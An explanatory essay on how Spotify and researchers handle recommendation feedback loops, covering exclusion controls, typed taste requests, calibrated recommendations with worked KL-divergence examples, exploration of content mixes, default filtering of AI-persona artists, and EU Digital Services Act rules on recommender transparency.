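Since February 2023, Spotify listeners have been able to exclude a playlist from their taste profile. Spotify then discounts plays from that playlist, including past ones. If it discounted only future plays, someone who had played white noise every night for a year might wait months to notice a difference. Songs on the playlist still count when they are played from somewhere else. The engineers put the filter in the few central systems that most features use, so it affects Home, Search, Radio and Discover Weekly. It doesn't affect the Recently Played list, which is a record of what people played, not an estimate of their taste.

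This would largely solve Ben's problem with averages, as long as he plays his rain recordings from one playlist. Since October 2025, people have also been able to exclude single tracks, according to Vice's *Spotify now lets you exclude songs from Taste Profile* (2025). Spotify offers this on free and paid accounts worldwide. Spotify's help page, *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, says only that excluded listening will have "less impact".

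More than 20 million people had used playlist exclusion by the time of the blog post. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) puts Spotify's total at more than 600 million users, so only about 3% had tried it. Those who did played about 4% more recommended music than before, and Spotify says they listen to nearly 10% more music overall. If both figures compare the same people over the same period, recommendations became a slightly smaller part of their listening. The figures don't show that exclusion caused the increase, because people who adjust their profile may already be getting more interested in the service. Before the launch, Spotify ran a randomised test with a message about the feature on some 100 editorial playlists, such as Deep Sleep. About 12% of people who saw the message clicked its button to open the menu. Spotify reports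 that those who used the feature listened more, but doesn't say by how much.

Exclusion is less useful against the feedback loop. Clara's history ended up 75% folk because the service kept recommending folk, although she picks it only 60% of the time. Excluding folk tracks would also remove evidence of the folk she chose herself. Spotify's public list of controls includes no way to exclude recommended plays as a group. She can turn off Autoplay, which would lower her adoption rate. If that rate fell from 50% to 25%, the folk share in her history would settle at about 64% instead of 75%.

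### Asking for something different

Spotify has two newer features for people who would rather say what they want. One, Prompted Playlist, creates a playlist from a written description and can refresh it daily or weekly. After a test in New Zealand, it reached paying subscribers in the US and Canada in January 2026 and in four more countries in February, according to The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026). Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* says the feature can use a person's full listening history. In principle, Anna could ask for songs she loved ten years ago and no longer plays, which a recommender that mostly uses recent plays would miss.

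Taste Profile, which Spotify announced in March 2026, shows listeners a written summary of their taste and lets them respond with notes. It has been available in the US since 23 September. Hypebot suggests that a listener might ask for more contemporary jazz, music for an early run, or fewer recommendations based on a passing obsession. Changes usually appear within a few hours, and listeners can edit or delete their notes.

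Spotify's help page *Taste Profile* says the notes affect only the Home page, so Anna's request for opera wouldn't change what Autoplay plays after an album. She also can't set rules such as "always show" or "never show". This restriction may be prudent, because a request for no electronic music led to more of it in an earlier test by Spotify's researchers. If she can't bear to hear a song after a break-up, she can "snooze" it, and Spotify won't suggest it anywhere for 30 days.

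There is little evidence on whether these features work. According to Spotify's *Plot Twist*, more than half of the people who used Prompted Playlist for podcasts found a show that was new to them. But people who ask for a new show are likely to find one, and Spotify doesn't say whether they kept listening or compare them with people who searched in the usual way. Its announcements of Taste Profile give no figures for how many people have used it or how their listening changed.

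A typed request still has an advantage over a play, because Anna can ask for music the service has never offered her. But the loop may also influence her request, because she writes it after reading a summary based on her listening history. Being told that she loves piano jazz could affect what she asks for.

### Calibrated recommendations

Engineers can also keep a listener's main interest from crowding out the others. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) proposed that a list contain each genre in the same proportion as the person's history. Steck worked at Netflix, and his example was about films. If someone had watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, about 70% of their recommendations should be romance.

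A recommender optimized for accuracy can easily produce a list with no action films for someone who watches 70% romance and 30% action. If its only data is the person's genre preferences, always predicting romance will be right 70% of the time. Predicting romance 70% of the time and action 30% will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Knowing which films are popular doesn't necessarily help. In the film ratings Steck used, the most popular romance was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. But this person is 2.33 times as likely to want romance as action. If the top film in each genre is equally popular with people who want that genre, this person is more likely to play the tenth romance than the top action film.

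To measure how far a list is from the target, Steck uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

C = Σ p(g) ln(p(g) / q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the listening history and q(g) is its share of the list. The adjusted share q̃ mixes in 1% of the history, because without this smoothing the divergence would be infinite whenever the list left out a genre the person had played.

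For a history of 70% folk and 30% jazz, lists of ten songs have these scores:

| Folk songs | Jazz songs | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the adjusted shares are 0.997 and 0.003, so the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.003), or −0.25 + 1.38. Most of the improvement comes from the first jazz song, because the measure heavily penalises leaving out a genre altogether.

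The service then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × C

where λ sets how much calibration matters. Suppose every folk song has a predicted relevance of 0.7 and every jazz song 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the best list has nine folk songs and one jazz song, because a second jazz song would cost more relevance than it gained in calibration. With λ at 0.9, the best list has seven and three. Steck recommends a fairly large λ. Since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten songs from a hundred candidates, the method builds the list one song at a time, always adding the song that most improves the total.

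The order of the list matters too. Three jazz songs at the bottom of a list of ten make up 30% of the songs, but if the attention each song gets is proportional to 1 divided by its position, they get only 11% of the attention. Steck's method can allow for this by giving higher positions more weight.

### When accuracy and calibration agree

Accuracy and variety conflict less when the listener will choose only one item. In an example from *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023), a person is in the mood for one of two genres and plays the best item of that genre on the list. Under the paper's assumptions, each further item of a genre adds less to the value of the best one. The first adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

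If the person wants folk 70% of the time and jazz 30%, a seventh folk song adds 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 and a third jazz song adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. An eighth folk song would add less than 0.09. The best list of ten therefore has seven folk songs and three jazz songs, even without a separate calibration rule. This reasoning suits a row of albums on a home page, from which Anna picks one. It suits Autoplay less well, because she hears every song unless she skips it.

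Researchers have seldom tested calibration on real users. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed 53 papers and found that 88% relied on recorded data and only one tested calibration on a live service. That test matched recommendations to how mainstream each person's past choices were, and it promoted less popular items without reducing clicks.

The survey also describes a study in which 40 Spotify users heard recommendations and chose some for a playlist. How strongly the recommendations favoured popular songs affected what people chose but had no significant effect on their satisfaction. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on satisfaction.

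### When the loop produced the history

Calibration treats the listening history as a fair record of taste. Suppose Clara's service adopts calibration after the loop has raised folk from 60% to 75% of her plays. The service would aim for 75% folk, and a list that matched this target would have a divergence of 0 even though it misrepresented her taste.

How long the distortion lasts depends on how much music Clara still chooses herself. At an adoption rate of 50%, half of her plays in the following month would be 60% folk and the other half 75%, so folk would make up 67.5% overall. If the service based its target on only the latest month, the share would fall to 63.8% a month later and 61.9% the month after that. The distortion would fade much more slowly if the target were an average over several years. At full adoption it would never fade, because Clara would play 75% folk every month and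 the service would keep recommending that share.

Calibration also can't uncover an interest that the service never gave a chance. Steck acknowledged that the basic method doesn't help people escape a filter bubble, because it recommends only genres they have already played. He suggested mixing the target with a second distribution that includes every genre:

new target = β × (spread over all genres) + (1 − β) × (listening history)

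With ten genres, an even spread and β at 0.2, a history of 70% folk and 30% jazz becomes a target of 58% folk, 26% jazz and 2% for each of the other eight. Someone has to choose β, and a listener who only ever wants folk may find even 2% opera annoying. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that without such an addition, calibration can make this listener's recommendations less varied than before.

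A service can set the target without using the listener's history. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) defines the target as how much of each genre a person wants to consume in the long run. If Clara told the service she wanted 60% folk, it could calibrate to that figure immediately. Her typed request would then have a precise effect on the ranking, but the problem of people asking for music they only wish they liked would remain.

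### Trying other mixes

A service can also find out by experiment which mix a person responds to. Feijer and colleagues did this for the balance between music and podcasts on Spotify's Home page. For each visit, a neural network uses past listening, the time and the device to predict how likely the person is to play something from the page under each of a set of possible mixes. The system normally uses the mix with the highest predicted likelihood, but 1.5% of the time it picks one at random. It then builds the page with Steck's formula, using the chosen mix as the target.

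Someone who opens Home twice a day would get a random mix about eleven times a year. That is too little to reveal much about one person, but the network learns from everyone's responses.

In a live test, Spotify compared this system with calibration based on each person's last 90 days of listening. With this system, podcast recommendations were 36.6% more likely to lead to a play, recommendations overall were 3.9% more likely to, and total listening time was 1.3% higher. These results are good evidence that past listening isn't the best guide to what people will play next, even when a service only wants more engagement. Spotify has used the system since March 2025.

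The experiment by Feijer and colleagues doesn't show that exploration broadens musical taste. It tested the balance of music and podcasts, not genres of music, and the network got the same reward for any play from the page. The random mixes also stayed near each person's usual one. Drawing them evenly from all the options gave worse results because many pages strayed too far from what people liked. Staying close makes sense commercially, but correcting a heavily distorted history may require a mix far from the usual one.

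Other music services use simpler methods. According to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), Amazon Music gives each type of content a set share of the recommendations. This increased engagement with content that takes longer to catch on, without reducing clicks. Douyin Music in China changes its weights by time of day to keep people out of repetitive loops. In tests on recorded data, Feijer and colleagues' system was 2.8% more accurate than a method like Amazon's.

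Designers could also penalise recommenders for changing listeners' preferences, or favour content with lasting usefulness, but researchers have so far tested those two methods only on simulated data. Listeners can undo any method by ignoring what it recommends, as they did when YouTube Music promoted new releases.

### Artists who don't exist

Most listeners may never touch these controls, so the service's defaults matter a great deal. On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced that it would leave "AI Personas" out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default. An AI Persona is an artist profile whose public identity appears to be AI-generated and doesn't represent a real person. Someone who follows such artists can still get their music in personalised recommendations.

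Artists can declare themselves AI Personas. Spotify also reviews profiles, labels those it believes qualify, and notifies the artists, who can appeal. The labels were due to appear from mid-September. In *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, Carman (2026) recalls the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose growing audience and AI-generated photos had started a debate about transparency the year before.

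The rule acts earlier than calibration, because it removes songs before any model ranks them. According to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026), listeners now have to find an AI Persona artist before Spotify will recommend it. With fewer plays, these artists also leave a recommender less data about who likes them. Spotify says listeners dislike discovering that an apparently human artist is invented, which is a stronger justification than deciding that AI music is bad for them. People who enjoy AI music can opt in, but those who would have enjoyed it and never come across it have no reason to do so.

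The rule covers identity, not how the music was made. Songs that a real musician generates with AI can still be recommended, and so can AI-generated songs released under an ordinary-looking name without a fake portrait. Spotify is also starting its reviews with artists above an audience threshold that it hasn't published. Deezer instead checks the recordings themselves for AI. By June 2026, it was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of all new deliveries.

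### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has two main rules on recommender systems. Article 27 applies to online platforms in general (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and requires them to tell users the main factors behind their recommendations and how important each one is relative to the others. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that platforms don't have to list every factor or reveal exact weights. For example, Anna could learn that saves matter, but not whether a save counts as much as two completed songs or ten.

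Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, goes further by requiring each recommender system to have at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's preferences. But it applies only to very large platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

In *Information on monthly active recipients in the EU under the DSA*, Spotify reported fewer than 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU for the six months to 16 February 2024. On that count, it didn't have to offer an option for recommendations without profiling. The company notes that the figure may differ from user numbers it reports elsewhere.

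Part of the difference could come from which listeners count towards the legal threshold for a very large service. While legislators were still negotiating the law, Spotify (2022) described itself as a hybrid platform, with content from users and other sources. It argued that the law should cover only the user-generated part, and that a service's size should be judged on that part alone. On that reading, someone who only plays albums from record labels wouldn't count towards the threshold, and it is uncertain whether even Article 27 covers the recommendations that person gets. Spotify publishes a general account of how its recommendations work, including the influence of commercial considerations, but the controls it lists don't include a switch to turn off personalisation everywhere.

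People who listen to music on YouTube may have stronger rights. In *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, Reviglio and Fabbri report that in October 2024 the European Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for more information about how their recommender systems work.

Spotify also asked for flexibility over any opt-out from personalisation, partly to keep promoting local music. That concern seems manageable, since an editorial playlist can promote Finnish bands to everyone in Finland without profiling anyone. A bigger difficulty is deciding what would replace the personalised recommendations. If the alternative were a chart of the most popular songs, Anna's past listening could no longer narrow what she was offered, but everyone else would get the same songs. Holtz and colleagues found a similar trade-off between individual and collective diversity in Spotify's podcast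 experiment.
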